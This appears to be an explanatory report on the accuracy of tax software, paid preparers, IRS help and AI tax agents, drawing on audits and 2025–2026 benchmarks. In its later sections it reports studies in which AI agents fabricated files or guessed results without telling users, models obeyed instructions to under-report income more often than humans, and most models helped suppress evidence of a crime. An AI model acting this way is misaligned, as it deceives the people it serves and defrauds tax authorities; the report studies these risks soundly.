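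A filer who acts on such an answer still owes the tax and the interest. In *Matto v. Commissioner*, decided in July 2026, a couple had amended their 2020 return, paid another $37,546 in tax and received a bill for $5,438 in interest. They said an IRS employee had told them by telephone that they would owe no interest. The Tax Court accepted their account of the call but ruled against them because wrong oral advice does not bind the IRS. As Current Federal Tax Developments' *Limitations of Interest Abatement Claims Under I.R.C. § 6404(e)(1)* explains, reasonable cause is never a ground for cancelling interest.

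Section 6404(f) of the Code requires the IRS to cancel a penalty that results from an employee's wrong written advice, provided the filer asked a specific question in writing, supplied accurate information and reasonably relied on the answer. Oral advice is harder to prove, but *Matto* shows that proof is not the only difficulty, since nobody disputed what the employee had said. The other difficulty is that an employee on the telephone cannot change the law that Congress passed, whereas section 6404(f) is a limited exception that Congress itself created. A filer can still offer oral advice as evidence of effort under the ordinary reasonable-cause test. The IRS's published instructions helped the Simonsens in that way.

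Online chat falls somewhere between the two. The IRS unit that collects overdue tax runs a chatbot that gives preprogrammed answers and can transfer people to an employee who types replies. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reports that the IRS had never assessed the accuracy of either service, and that 29 chatbot responses gave too little information or none that was useful. An employee's typed answer to a typed question arguably meets the terms of section 6404(f) if the filer saves the transcript. The chatbot's answers are also in writing, but the chatbot is not an "officer or employee" of the IRS, as the section requires.

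## How often do tax software and human preparers get returns wrong?

Government auditors have run invented taxpayers through tax programs and visited preparers undercover, and both the software and the preparers did badly. But the auditors counted such different things for each that their figures don't show which is more accurate. These tests are still better evidence than court cases about penalties, which can't show how often tax software goes wrong because they include only filers whose errors the IRS caught and who then contested the penalties.

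### Tests of tax software

TIGTA, the IRS's auditor, tested five programs for preparing 2003 returns. It used six made-up cases, with incomes from $25,000 to $75,000, and four of the five programs got some of them wrong. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve Tax Software Packages* (2005) lists three kinds of error:

- Four programs gave head-of-household benefits to a taxpayer whose dependent brother or sister had lived in the home for four months. The law required more than half the year.
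- The same four allowed an exemption and the child tax credit for a foster child who had lived there for less than the required 12 months.
- Two programs miscalculated the penalty for paying too little tax during the year.

The programs' built-in error checks missed all of this. TIGTA passed its cases to the IRS, which adapted two of them and tested them on 13 programs available through its website. Seven had the same or similar problems. Two of the developers confirmed TIGTA's results and promised corrections for the next season. The IRS asked TIGTA not to contact the other two directly, and TIGTA did not know whether they fixed their programs.

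The first two errors are about who qualifies for a benefit, and the IRS's acceptance test was poorly designed to catch them. Developers chose from 37 sample returns, and the facts in every sample met the requirements of the law, so a program that also gave a credit to people who didn't qualify could still pass. TIGTA wanted the IRS to do more testing on the software its own employees and volunteers used. The IRS refused, arguing that this would delay both the software and the processing of returns.

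TIGTA tested tax software again in 2006, using programs from the Free File Alliance, a group of companies that offer free tax returns through the IRS website. This time, some of the errors cost filers money. TIGTA's *Additional Action Is Needed to Expand the Use and Improve the Administration* (2007) reports that programs from a quarter of the companies would not let a taxpayer claim the earned income credit or the credit for child care without also claiming the child as a dependant, although the law allowed it. Programs from 45% of the companies, possibly including some of the same ones, asked too few questions to establish whether the taxpayer could claim a dependant. These programs calculated the tax correctly for anyone who already knew whether they could claim one, but people often use tax software because they don't know the rules.

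TIGTA reported these errors to the IRS, which said it would tell the companies. When the auditors repeated the tests in February 2007, the errors were still there. The agreement between the IRS and the companies did not require them to correct mistakes they knew about. The IRS also rejected a proposal to test common situations before each filing season, saying it would be "a monumental challenge" to check how accurately commercial software applies the law. Senator Max Baucus, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, replied that if the IRS couldn't make its partners get the software right, it had "a bad agreement", according to Lincoln Daily News (2007).

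The IRS was right that nobody can test every combination of facts, and TIGTA agreed. But TIGTA's auditors had found serious errors with four simple cases and a small staff. Testing a few dozen common situations each year would have been a modest job for an agency that was sending millions of people to these products.

GAO's *Tax Administration* (2009) reviewed existing evidence and ran no new tests. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that TIGTA's test results could not be generalised because TIGTA had not chosen its programs or cases at random. Invented cases also don't show how real people use a program. Industry officials told GAO that they spent tens of millions of dollars a year on testing and employed hundreds of tax analysts. GAO still thought the IRS should study the risks, because individuals had used commercial software for more than 39 million returns in 2007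 and even a small improvement in the software's guidance could raise a lot of revenue. For example, some programs had been answering "no" by default to the question of whether the filer had a foreign bank account.

The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations and hired the MITRE Corporation to study the risks of relying on tax software. *Electronic Tax Preparation and Filing Risk Assessment*, a set of slides on the project by Gattos, an IRS official, lists accuracy as a risk, along with security, privacy, reliability and the burden on taxpayers. GAO closed the related recommendation after MITRE briefed officials on the first phase in 2012, but GAO's summary gives no error rate for any product. TIGTA's tests, now about 20 years old, are good evidence that commercial software can misapply common rules and still pass the IRS's checks, but weak evidence of how often today's products do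 so.

### Three faults and who paid for them

In early 2013, a change to Form 8863 delayed refunds for more than half a million people. Students and their families use the form to claim tax credits for college costs, and that year the IRS started requiring a "yes" or "no" to certain questions on it. H&R Block kept leaving a question blank when the answer was "no", according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *2013 tax filing season gets crazier for some H&R Block, TurboTax customers*. IRS computers treated each blank as missing information and suspended the return.

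TIGTA's *Late Legislation Delayed the Filing of Tax Returns and Issuance of Refunds* (2013) reports that the fault affected 583,848 returns, a quarter of all returns claiming the main college credit between February 14 and 22. TIGTA attributes the error to "a limited number" of software companies, which it does not name. The Los Angeles Times' *H&R Block error causing lengthy tax refund delays for customers* (2013), citing the IRS, reports that 600,000 customers of H&R Block alone were affected. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the company had not published its own figure. H&R Block was clearly responsible for a large share, but the exact number is uncertain.

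H&R Block said that it had prepared the returns accurately and that the "no" answers had dropped out during transmission, according to Star Tribune's *Glitch in tax filing software delays 660,000 refunds for taxpayers claiming education*. Its chief executive, Bill Cobb, nevertheless apologised to customers and wrote that "we made a mistake" in a letter reprinted in *H&R Block Class Action Lawsuit Filed*. The IRS first expected the repairs to take up to eight weeks but finished most of them in two to four. About 7,000 people were still waiting for refunds on May 9.

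One customer, an unemployed student, told the Los Angeles Times that the delayed refund was meant for rent and that they would probably have to turn to a cash-advance lender instead. The delay also threatened student aid applications, which use information from tax returns. A guarantee that covers only penalties and interest doesn't help these customers, because a late refund causes neither. Customers sued, and one complaint accused the company of breaking its promise of "100% accuracy", according to Truth in Advertising. In December 2015, the two sides asked a federal court to approve a class settlement that would pay eligible customers without any admission of liability (*In Re H and R Block IRS Form 8863 Litigation settlement agreement*, 2015).

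For about 13 hours on the filing deadline in 2007, Intuit's customers could not reliably send their returns through the company's systems. GAO found that the disruption affected about 171,000 returns. The IRS extended the deadline for these customers and charged no late-filing penalties. Intuit refunded its electronic filing fees for that period and agreed to pay any other penalties. A single filer whose software crashed that evening would probably have owed the late-filing penalty, because courts don't accept reliance on software as an excuse. Intuit's customers avoided it because so many of them had the same problem at once and the IRS could see that Intuit was at fault.

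The IRS caused the third fault. Each year, it gives software developers detailed specifications for electronic returns and programs its own computers to match. For 2001 returns, its computers did not accept a brother, sister, niece or nephew as a qualifying child for the child tax credit, although the law did. The developers had received the correct rule for that credit, so the IRS could reject a return that the software had prepared correctly. For the earned income credit, the developers' specifications were wrong too.

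A software developer noticed the earned income error and told the IRS, which found the other error while investigating. The IRS published its last correction on January 7, 2003, after companies had released their programs for 2002 returns. The developer that supplied software to the IRS's walk-in centres said it was too late to change the program and suggested that staff override it by hand. In late February, the IRS told staff to do this for the child tax credit and added that they "may want to review" the returns they had already finished.

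Because the IRS had not kept complete records of the returns it rejected, TIGTA could not work out how many families lost a credit. The child tax credit was worth up to $600 per child. TIGTA did find that the IRS had rejected electronic returns from 56,143 taxpayers for 2001 over a broader set of problems with the two credits, including wrong birth dates. Some people resubmitted their returns dozens of times, and 7,418 gave up and filed on paper. Filers lost credits or time because of the government's error, which no supplier's guarantee would have covered.

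### The IRS's chatbot

In March 2025, TIGTA followed 206 paths through the menus of the IRS's debt-collection chatbot, a simpler kind of program that does not use generative AI. It found 29 inadequate responses, a rate of 14%. Some led to broken links, and one offered a form without explaining how to fill it in. The chatbot's search box failed on 44 of the 53 terms that the auditors typed, including "Debit Card", and sometimes replied with computer code.

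At the end of each session, the chatbot asked users whether its information had been helpful, but the IRS told the auditors that it did not collect or review the answers. The IRS repaired the links and the list of search terms after TIGTA complained, which suggests that it could have fixed them much earlier if it had been checking for problems.

These figures are a poor measure of how well the chatbot knows tax law, because it mostly deals with payments and notices, and TIGTA counted unhelpful responses as well as wrong ones. They are an even poorer guide to the AI assistants in consumer tax products. An assistant built on a language model will rarely fail to recognise a phrase like "debit card". The greater danger is a confident wrong answer, which is harder for the user to notice than a broken link. One taxpayer, for example, was advised not to bother reporting cryptocurrency income under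 $3,000.

### Paid preparers and IRS staff

In 2006 and 2014, GAO investigators posed as customers at commercial tax preparers, and GAO reported that most of the preparers got the refund wrong. In the 19 visits in 2014, the errors ranged from a refund $52 too small to one $3,718 too large. Preparers left out cash tips and business income, or claimed the earned income credit for a child who didn't qualify. Some also failed to sign the return or give their identification number.

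A preparer who leaves out cash tips either didn't ask about them or chose not to report what the customer said. Unlike misreading a complicated rule, neither is something a program can easily prevent. The visits show that a customer could receive a badly wrong return from an ordinary shop, but they can't be used to estimate a national error rate because of how GAO selected the preparers.

IRS audit data cover many more returns. GAO analysed a sample of audited returns for 2006 to 2009 and estimated that 60% of paid preparers' returns contained errors, compared with 50% of self-prepared returns. Its later analysis of returns for 2009 to 2011 covered only refundable credits, which can produce a payment even for someone who owes no tax. Preparers without professional credentials had higher error rates on these credits than credentialed preparers, trained volunteers and people who did their own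 returns.

The IRS's own employees did not do much better when TIGTA tested them at walk-in centres in 2025. The IRS requires them to answer tax questions with an online tool that asks about the taxpayer's situation and then gives an answer. Staff often skipped the tool, which was at least part of the problem because it should have given them the right answer. Managers told TIGTA that some employees had tried to answer questions beyond their training, while others found it hard to switch from account problems to technical ones.

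### Why the figures don't produce a ranking

These percentages can't be ranked to choose between a preparer and a program, because each is a share of something different.

| Test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TIGTA, software for 2003 returns | Programs that got at least one case wrong | 4 of 5 |
| IRS repeat of that test | Programs with the same or similar problems | 7 of 13 |
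| GAO, paid preparers, 2006–2009 | Audited returns with errors | 60% |
| GAO, self-prepared returns, 2006–2009 | Audited returns with errors | 50% |
| TIGTA, IRS walk-in centres, 2025 | Visits with a wrong answer, out of those that received full help | 28 of 61 |
| TIGTA, IRS chatbot, 2025 | Menu paths with an inadequate response | 29 of 206 |

The 80% failure rate for software is the share of programs with at least one error, not the share of customers who got a wrong return. A program that mishandles a situation involving foster children fails the test even if only one customer in 500 is in that situation. A human preparer might handle that situation correctly and still make careless mistakes on half of their other returns.

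The 60% and 50% figures at least measure the same thing, but for different groups of taxpayers. TIGTA observed that people with more complicated returns are more likely to use a professional or tax software. A preparer with difficult clients could therefore have a higher error rate than people who do their own simple returns, yet be more accurate than they would be on the same return. The figures also count small and large errors alike.

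Most paid preparers also use software. According to GAO, in 2007 paid preparers used professional software for 77.7 million returns, and individuals used consumer software for 39.5 million. Only 21.2 million returns were done by hand, some of them by paid preparers. A comparison of paid and self-prepared returns is therefore mostly between two groups of software users. If a preparer types a wrong figure into a program with a faulty formula, the audit records one incorrect return and does not separate the two causes.

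None of these official studies made a fair comparison between preparers, people using consumer software and AI agents. A fair comparison would have each group prepare returns for the same set of realistic taxpayers, with messy papers and incomplete memories. It would also weight each case by how common it is and record how much tax each error involved.

### Scattered mistakes and repeated ones

Even if human preparers and tax software had the same error rate, the software's errors would be more likely to occur together. Suppose 1,000 filers have the same unusual item on their returns. If each uses a different preparer, and each preparer independently has a 5% chance of misreading the rule, about 50 returns will be wrong, usually between 36 and 64. If all 1,000 instead use one program, and there is a 5% chance that its developer misread the rule, there is a 5% chance that every return will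 be wrong and a 95% chance that every return will be right. The average is 50 errors in both cases.

Real preparers' errors are not fully independent. A preparer who misunderstands a rule will probably repeat the mistake for other clients, and the walk-in centres show that employees in different offices can get the same question wrong. Separate programs also share errors. Four of the five that TIGTA tested made the same two errors about siblings and foster children. In 2006, 11 of the 20 Free File companies made the same programming mistake, which labelled almost 35,000 returns as free when the taxpayers had paid for them. That mistake did not change anyone's tax, but shared errors make running a return through a second program weaker protection than it seems.

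Repetition can make a fault easier to find when the returns show visible signs of it. In 2013, hundreds of thousands of returns arrived with the same blank boxes, and the IRS noticed because its computers were checking for them. The foster-child error would have left no such sign, because a return that wrongly claims the credit looks the same as one from a parent who qualifies, even if 100,000 returns contain the error. The IRS would have to audit enough of them to notice a pattern and then trace it to one program.

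In 2009, GAO found that the identification number on electronic returns did not show the IRS which tax software package or version a taxpayer had used, and that paper returns needed no such number. GAO reports that since January 2012, the IRS has required software companies to print a three-letter code on the paper forms their programs produce. This code would not identify an AI agent that had typed the figures into the program. If the same agent worked on several companies' websites, its errors would be spread across them and could look like ordinary mistakes by their customers.

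A company can fix its program once for all later customers, whereas 50 preparers who misread a rule would each have to learn that they were wrong. But the fix doesn't correct returns that people have already filed. The IRS could deal with the blank boxes in 2013 as a group because each form was missing only one answer. If a program had given 100,000 people the wrong deduction, each of them might have needed a new calculation and an amended return. The Free File companies' errors also show that a fault can remain after someone reports it if nobody can require the company to fix it.

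Mistakes by AI agents probably fall somewhere between these two patterns. Thousands of customers may rely on the same model, so its tendency to get a rule wrong could affect many of them, as a bad formula would. But the model might answer correctly for one filer and wrongly for another in the same position because they phrased a question differently or uploaded different papers. Such inconsistent errors would be harder to spot than a blank box on every form, and the supplier could not be sure of removing them by changing one line of code.

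## How accurate and how honest are AI agents that prepare tax returns?

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI models on invented taxpayers, much as TIGTA's auditors once tested tax software. In the newest tests, the best models complete about two-thirds of returns without an error when they do all the work themselves. They do much better when a conventional program does the calculations, but that program cannot check whether the facts it receives are complete or true. There is less evidence on honesty, and the main study used models that are several generations old.

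### How one wrong line spoils a return

The oldest of these tests, *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025), comes from Column Tax, a tax-engine company that is now part of Aiwyn. It tested four models on 51 fairly simple federal returns for 2024. The models received every fact they needed in an orderly data file, so they only had to calculate. A return counted as correct if every scored line on Form 1040 matched the right answer to the dollar. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of the lines right but only 32% of the returns.

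Small error rates add up quickly over a whole return. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each of 20 independent lines right, it will complete about 82% of returns (0.99^20) without an error. At 95% per line, the figure falls to 36%, and at Gemini's 81%, it would be less than 2%.

Gemini did far better than that because the lines on a tax return are not independent. One mistake often makes several later lines wrong, so the errors cluster on some returns while others have none. In one case, a smaller Gemini model used the wrong poverty-level figure when calculating a health insurance credit. The result went onto a second form, then back onto Form 1040, where it changed the total tax.

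Some of the errors were tiny. For taxable income below $100,000, the IRS requires filers to look up their tax in a table, but the models often applied the percentage rates directly. On $26,000 of income, this gave one head of household a tax of $2,789 instead of $2,792. Allowing a $5 difference on each line would have raised the share of returns Gemini got right from 32% to 52%. A $3 error hardly matters to the filer, and the IRS lets an e-file provider change the tax by up to $14 without a new signature. The 48% of returns that would still be wrong is a better measure of how many had a real problem.

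### Tests of newer models

Columbia University's DAPLab has built a test that covers more of the job. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, which the lab called TaxBench during development, uses 55 invented taxpayers with returns for 2025. An agent starts with some of the facts, a collection of IRS guidance and an empty workbook. It has to get the remaining facts by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what the agent asks, and it has 30 minutes for each case. DAPLab reports three measures for nine models:

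- Final return accuracy is the share of cases in which the final outcome on Form 1040 is right. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 81.8%.
- Field accuracy is the share of correct entries among the fields that an accountant marked for checking. Fable 5.1 led here too, with 91.9%.
- Perfect filing accuracy is the share of cases in which all of those fields are right. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 64.0%.

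A filer might care most about the first measure, because it is closest to what they will owe. But an error that doesn't change this year's tax can still cause trouble later, for example if it misstates a loss carried forward to next year.

These scores don't predict how often an ordinary filer would get a wrong return. DAPLab chose its cases to cover 63 different tax issues, so they are probably harder than the return of someone with one job and a savings account. The published results also don't include accountants working on the same cases. The strongest models make most of their errors on a few issues, and Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs is 5.2 times its average. A supplier that knew this could send returns involving those issues to a person.

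micro1's *Realm* starts from realistic wage statements, investment papers and descriptions of life events. The model has to decide which forms to file and complete them all. In April 2026, micro1 tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scoring each return on at least 20 points. The models passed about 50% of the checks on copying a figure from a document, 40% of those on intermediate sums such as total deductions, and 23% of those on final values such as the refund. micro1 has since added scores for newer models, but its published analysis covers only these three, so the percentages are out of date. The decline from copying to final values fits the way errors spread in TaxCalcBench. The low score for copying also suggests that a test with tidy inputs, like TaxCalcBench, leaves out a difficult part of the work.

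Corporate tax research is a different task, and the best evidence on it is Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), updated on September 4. Agents answer 193 questions that a company's tax department might research, using web search and a tool that looks up statutes and regulations. Tax experts wrote an average of about 24 checks per question, and another language model grades the answers against them. An answer scores zero if it fails any check the experts considered essential. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of checks it passes, reduced by up to 30% if its citations don't lead to real, authoritative documents.

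Claude Fable 5.1 had the best average, 77.6%, but it passed every check on only 49.2% of the questions. The highest score was 88.0% for calculations and 73.2% for forms and filings, which includes working out what a company must file and producing the documents. This suggests that a model can be better at finding the right number than at identifying which form is due. The questions include no personal returns, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would prepare a family's Form 1040.

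Vals AI also published the results for one question, about state tax credits for partners in New York and California. Of the 18 models, 12 scored zero, and 11 of those failed the same essential check, on how New York treats a partner with credits from several businesses. Rivet's *TaxBench* describes a client misled by another shared error. Three chatbots had all wrongly said that New York would tax a gain on company shares that federal law exempts, and the client was pricing moving trucks to leave the state before the sale.

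Rivet, an accounting firm, tested models from spring 2026 and earlier on more than 500 prompts, many of them based on its clients' real questions. It emphasizes reliability, defined as the chance of answering correctly five times in a row. The best score on tax knowledge falls from 84.2% on the first try to 42.3% on this measure. However, 42.3% equals 0.842^5, and the firm's other reliability scores follow the same formula, so Rivet seems to have calculated them instead of running each question five times. The formula works only if every question is equally hard. A model tends to get easy questions right every time and hard ones wrong every time, so its true score would probably be higher. Rivet's concern is still reasonable, because Bock and colleagues ran each model four times and found that its answers varied.

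### What Tax AI's 97% measures

Tax AI, the drafting system from OpenAI and Thrive Holdings, has the largest published record on real clients, covering 7,000 returns at accounting firms in the Crete network. Srinivasan and colleagues, who work for the two companies, report that the share of drafts with at least 75% of their fields right rose from a quarter at launch to 86% six weeks later, and that the system saves accountants about a third of their preparation time.

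This is rapid improvement, but 75% is a low threshold. A draft with 100 fields could meet it with 25 of them wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues also tracked how many drafts were 90% and 100% right. They write that both shares grew even faster, but give no figures. The share of drafts that were completely right would be the most useful number for anyone thinking of filing without a review.

The companies also claim that Tax AI drafts returns with "up to 97% accuracy". They do not define accuracy, and "up to" means that 97% is the top of a range. The figure is most likely the share of fields that Tax AI filled in correctly on its best batch or type of return. A system that got each of 20 independent fields right 97% of the time would complete only 54% of returns without an error.

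These numbers don't measure how Tax AI would do on its own. Srinivasan and colleagues score a draft by comparing it with the return the accountant eventually filed, so if the system and the accountant both overlook the same income, the error counts as a correct answer. The system also has help that an unsupervised agent would lack. Accountants choose which papers to upload and add notes about the client, and some values come from the previous year's return in the firm's tax software. Accountants also fill in the fields Tax AI leaves blank, whereas an agent filing alone would have to send the return with the blank, guess, or stop and ask.

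The comparison could also make Tax AI look worse than it is, because an accountant may change an entry out of preference. The engineers try to exclude such changes, but to do so they must judge which differences are real errors. A better test would compare a random sample of drafts, taken before any accountant had seen them, with returns that independent experts prepared from the same papers.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a tax engine

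Tax AI reads the client's papers, pulls out the figures, records where each one came from and enters them in the matching fields of a separate tax engine, which calculates the tax using fixed formulas. TurboTax also keeps its engine separate from its AI features. Money reports that in the company's tests, models confused tax years and deadlines, missed new tax benefits and fell short on calculations even after training on the relevant tax code.

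One question in Rivet's test is how much tax credit a parent with an income of $28,050 gets for spending $15,000 on the care of a four-year-old. By law, only $3,000 of the cost counts for one child, and the rate at that income is 28%, so the credit is $840. Many models applied the limit correctly but then used the more common 20% rate, which gives $600. An engine would avoid this error because it looks up the rate every time.

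Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, measured the difference in October 2026 by running newer models on the TaxCalcBench cases, updated for 2025 returns. The models first calculated each return directly, with and without web search. Each model then turned the tax forms and instructions into a program, which calculated the returns. Han and colleagues tried three ways of writing the program, and the last column gives the best result for each model.

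| Model | Returns correct, calculated directly | Directly, with web search | With a program the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | Not reported | 95% |

Without web search, the newest models did only slightly better than Gemini had in 2025, though they were tested on a different year's tax rules. The contrast between calculating returns directly and writing a program to do it was clearest for Kimi K3, which calculated almost no returns correctly but wrote a program that got nearly all of them right. The columns may not cover exactly the same returns. The paper describes 51, but the percentages are consistent with 50 for direct calculation and 40 for the programs. This could shift the results by a few points, far less than the gap between the columns.

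In the method that gives the paper its title, the model writes a small function for each cell on a form. The researchers run these functions on sample returns with known answers, and the model rewrites any function that produces a wrong value until every cell matches or the attempts run out. The researchers then freeze the program and run it on returns it has never processed. Having a separate function for each cell makes errors easier to find, because a wrong refund can be traced to the first incorrect cell.

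A perfect score on these returns doesn't prove that the program is right for every taxpayer. The test cases exercised about 73% of the program's branches, the alternative paths it takes for different situations. When Han and colleagues compared 50 of Opus 5.5's functions with a reference version, they proved that 43 were equivalent and found differences in seven. Six were mistakes by Opus, and the seventh was a mistake in the reference version, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 limit instead of $200,000.

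The engine cannot correct a bad input. In the childcare example, it will apply the right rate to $3,000 of costs even if the $15,000 was for school fees, which don't qualify. It will give a credit for a child who lived elsewhere most of the year if the agent enters the wrong number of months. If the filer never mentions a cash job, the engine will calculate the tax without that income. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) lists similar sources of error in value added tax, including putting a product in the wrong category, choosing the wrong country's rules and missing an exemption.

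### Missing and contradictory facts

Filers sometimes forget things or contradict themselves. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, tested how six models handle such mistakes. From 91 short tax problems, they made 78 versions that lacked a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income, and 108 that contained a contradiction, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately. The models could give an amount of tax or decline to answer.

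Four of the models had solved about 90% or more of the original problems, though the researchers accepted any answer within 10% of the right one. These four usually declined when a number was missing. When the facts contradicted each other, they declined at most 15% of the time, and in 63% to 76% of cases they gave the answer to the original problem with no sign that anything was wrong. A tax engine that received such a figure would have no basis for flagging it.

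The same models caught 75% to 83% of the contradictions when the researchers asked them to check the facts instead of calculating the tax. Adding this check before each answer lowered accuracy on problems without contradictions by at most about five percentage points, so a supplier would find it hard to justify leaving it out. However, the contradictions in the test were obvious. A slight mismatch between a bank statement and a filer's account of their business would be harder to spot.

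A form's required fields can also lead a model to invent an answer. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social media post with thousands of likes but no visible replies, then asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in one of 40 trials when it could answer in ordinary sentences, but in all 40 when it had to fill in a required field from a fixed list of moods. Adding "insufficient evidence" to the list reduced that number to zero. The nine smaller open models still invented answers at least 60% of the time when given that option.

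Usman's test did not involve tax, but it is relevant because tax forms have many required boxes. If a form asks whether the filer has a foreign bank account and the agent hasn't been told, the safe design lets the agent ask the filer instead of having to answer "yes" or "no". Some agents do ask. When PYMNTS tried Perplexity's tax agent, it requested a Social Security number partway through, but it completed the form even though the testers refused to give one. That does no harm in a draft that a person will finish, but an agent with permission to submit the return should stop if the number is missing.

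Agents may also hide a failure from the person they work for. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents often guessed a result, used a different source or fabricated a file without reporting it. If a tax agent did this after failing to download a brokerage statement, the filer could receive a plausible return and have no reason to check it.

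### What happens when the filer wants to cheat

Filers can also ask an agent to be dishonest. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first two, participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported their own rolls, and others had a machine report for them. How they instructed the machine greatly affected how honest the reports were.

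| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves, without a machine | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. A tax product with a button for the biggest possible refund might have a similar effect. The comparison isn't exact, because profit was the opposite of accuracy on the dial, while a filer who wants a big refund may only want every deduction the law allows.

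In another experiment, participants played a tax game in which they earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to report their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. They wrote instructions for a person or a language model to report for them. They asked the language models to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

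The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents followed 26% of the instructions that told them to cheat fully, even though they could earn a bonus for obeying. GPT-4 followed 61%, according to a summary of the study by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied more than half the time. Both people and GPT-4 followed honest instructions over 96% of the time.

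Köbis and colleagues then tried adding warnings. General reminders about fairness had a limited effect. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. The researchers found this discouraging because someone would have to write a separate ban for every kind of task. That is a serious problem for a general-purpose agent but a small one for a tax product, because its supplier knows the task in advance and could add the ban to every request automatically.

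Competition may work against such safeguards. In another experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls, and they preferred dishonest ones. Suppliers that advertise large refunds could face the same demand for dishonest agents.

In the tax game, nobody signed under penalties of perjury, and the human agents could not lose a licence or face preparer penalties, so real preparers may refuse more often than the people in the game did. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current products.

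No published study appears to have asked the models of 2026 to leave income off a tax return. In the closest study, *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether 16 models would help a company suppress evidence of a violent crime. Most did, but the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted. The researchers caution that those models may have trained on similar scenarios or detected that they were being tested. A model that refuses to cover up a violent crime also might not refuse a far more ordinary request, such as leaving out $3,000 of cash income.

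## Who should check a filing before it goes in, and do checks work?

Even the best AI models make an error on about a third of test returns when they work alone, so someone or something has to check an agent's draft. The filer, a paid professional, a second program or the authority that receives the return could do this, and they have different information. The filer knows where the children lived, the accountant knows the depreciation rules, and the IRS has the employer's copy of the wage statement.

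| Error | Filer | Professional | Second program or AI | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages misread from a document | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it reads the document again | Usually, by matching |
| Child lived elsewhere most of the year | Yes | Only by asking | Only if the papers conflict | Rarely without an audit |
| Cash job left out | Yes | Only by asking | Rarely | Rarely without an audit |
| Outdated depreciation rule | Rarely | Yes | Perhaps | Rarely without an audit |
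| Wrong bank account for the refund | Yes | If the client's details are on file | If it has the right details | Rarely |

These are the errors each could catch with reasonable effort. The evidence on how often people make that effort is less encouraging.

### What a filer can verify

A person without tax training can check names, dependants, bank details and the income printed on a wage statement. The income is worth checking because, Entrepreneur reports, tax experts have found that chatbots misread digits on tax documents. It takes an expert to check whether the law allows a deduction or how many years a piece of equipment takes to depreciate.

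Missing items are harder to find than wrong ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, points out that a reviewer can look up a citation that is in the document, but can find a missing one only by redoing the work. Someone checking their own tax return has an advantage over a lawyer reading a brief, because they lived through the year and may remember an omitted cash job if prompted.

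Many filers don't check their tax returns. In a Sign.com survey, 44% of respondents assumed their return was correct because software or a professional had produced it, according to Newswav's *IRS Flags Risky Tax Behavior Affecting Millions of Americans*. Sign.com sells e-signature software, so it is not a neutral source, but an experiment with real money suggests the same thing.

In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, Fonseca and Grimshaw asked 554 UK taxpayers to complete a return for an invented person with self-employment and rental income. Participants kept more money if they declared less, but risked a random audit and a fine. Some started with a blank form, while others had the self-employment income already filled in with a figure that was correct, too low or too high.

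When the form was pre-filled with a correct figure, 99% of participants submitted the right amount for that item, compared with 75% of those who started with a blank form. When the pre-filled figure was too high, 40% declared too much income overall, and 28 of those 35 people had left the wrong figure unchanged. This is the experiment's clearest sign of inattention, because over-declaring only cost them money. When the figure was too low, some people who left it unchanged were probably cheating.

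Fonseca and Grimshaw also tried three ways of getting people to correct the low figure. When participants had to click a tick-box before they could edit the number, fewer of them filed correctly. A permanent message about what most people declare had no clear effect. The same message worked better when it appeared only after someone entered a suspiciously low amount, raising the average declared liability from 49,456 to 55,660 units of the experiment's currency, but it didn't significantly increase the number of people who filed correctly. The message also mentioned audits, so fear of an audit may explain part of the effect.

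The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger experiment that fits the tick-box result. In that experiment, 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, and they were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

### A one-page approval screen

These findings suggest what an AI filing agent should show before it submits a simple return. Suppose Dana has one job, a savings account and an eight-year-old daughter, Maya. Her screen gives this year's refund next to last year's, and then six items:

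| Item | What the screen shows | Where it came from | What Dana does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $46,200 | Picture of box 1 on her wage statement | Compares the digits |
| Interest | $310 | Picture of the bank's form | Compares the digits |
| Dependant | Maya, and an empty box for months at home | Assumption from last year's return | Types the number of months |
| Unusual claim | $3,000 for childcare, nothing last year | Receipts from an after-school club | Confirms that it was not for school fees |
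| Missing paper | No form from last year's weekend job | Comparison with last year's return | Uploads it, or states that the job ended |
| Refund account | Account ending 4471 | Dana's entry in February | Confirms that it is hers |

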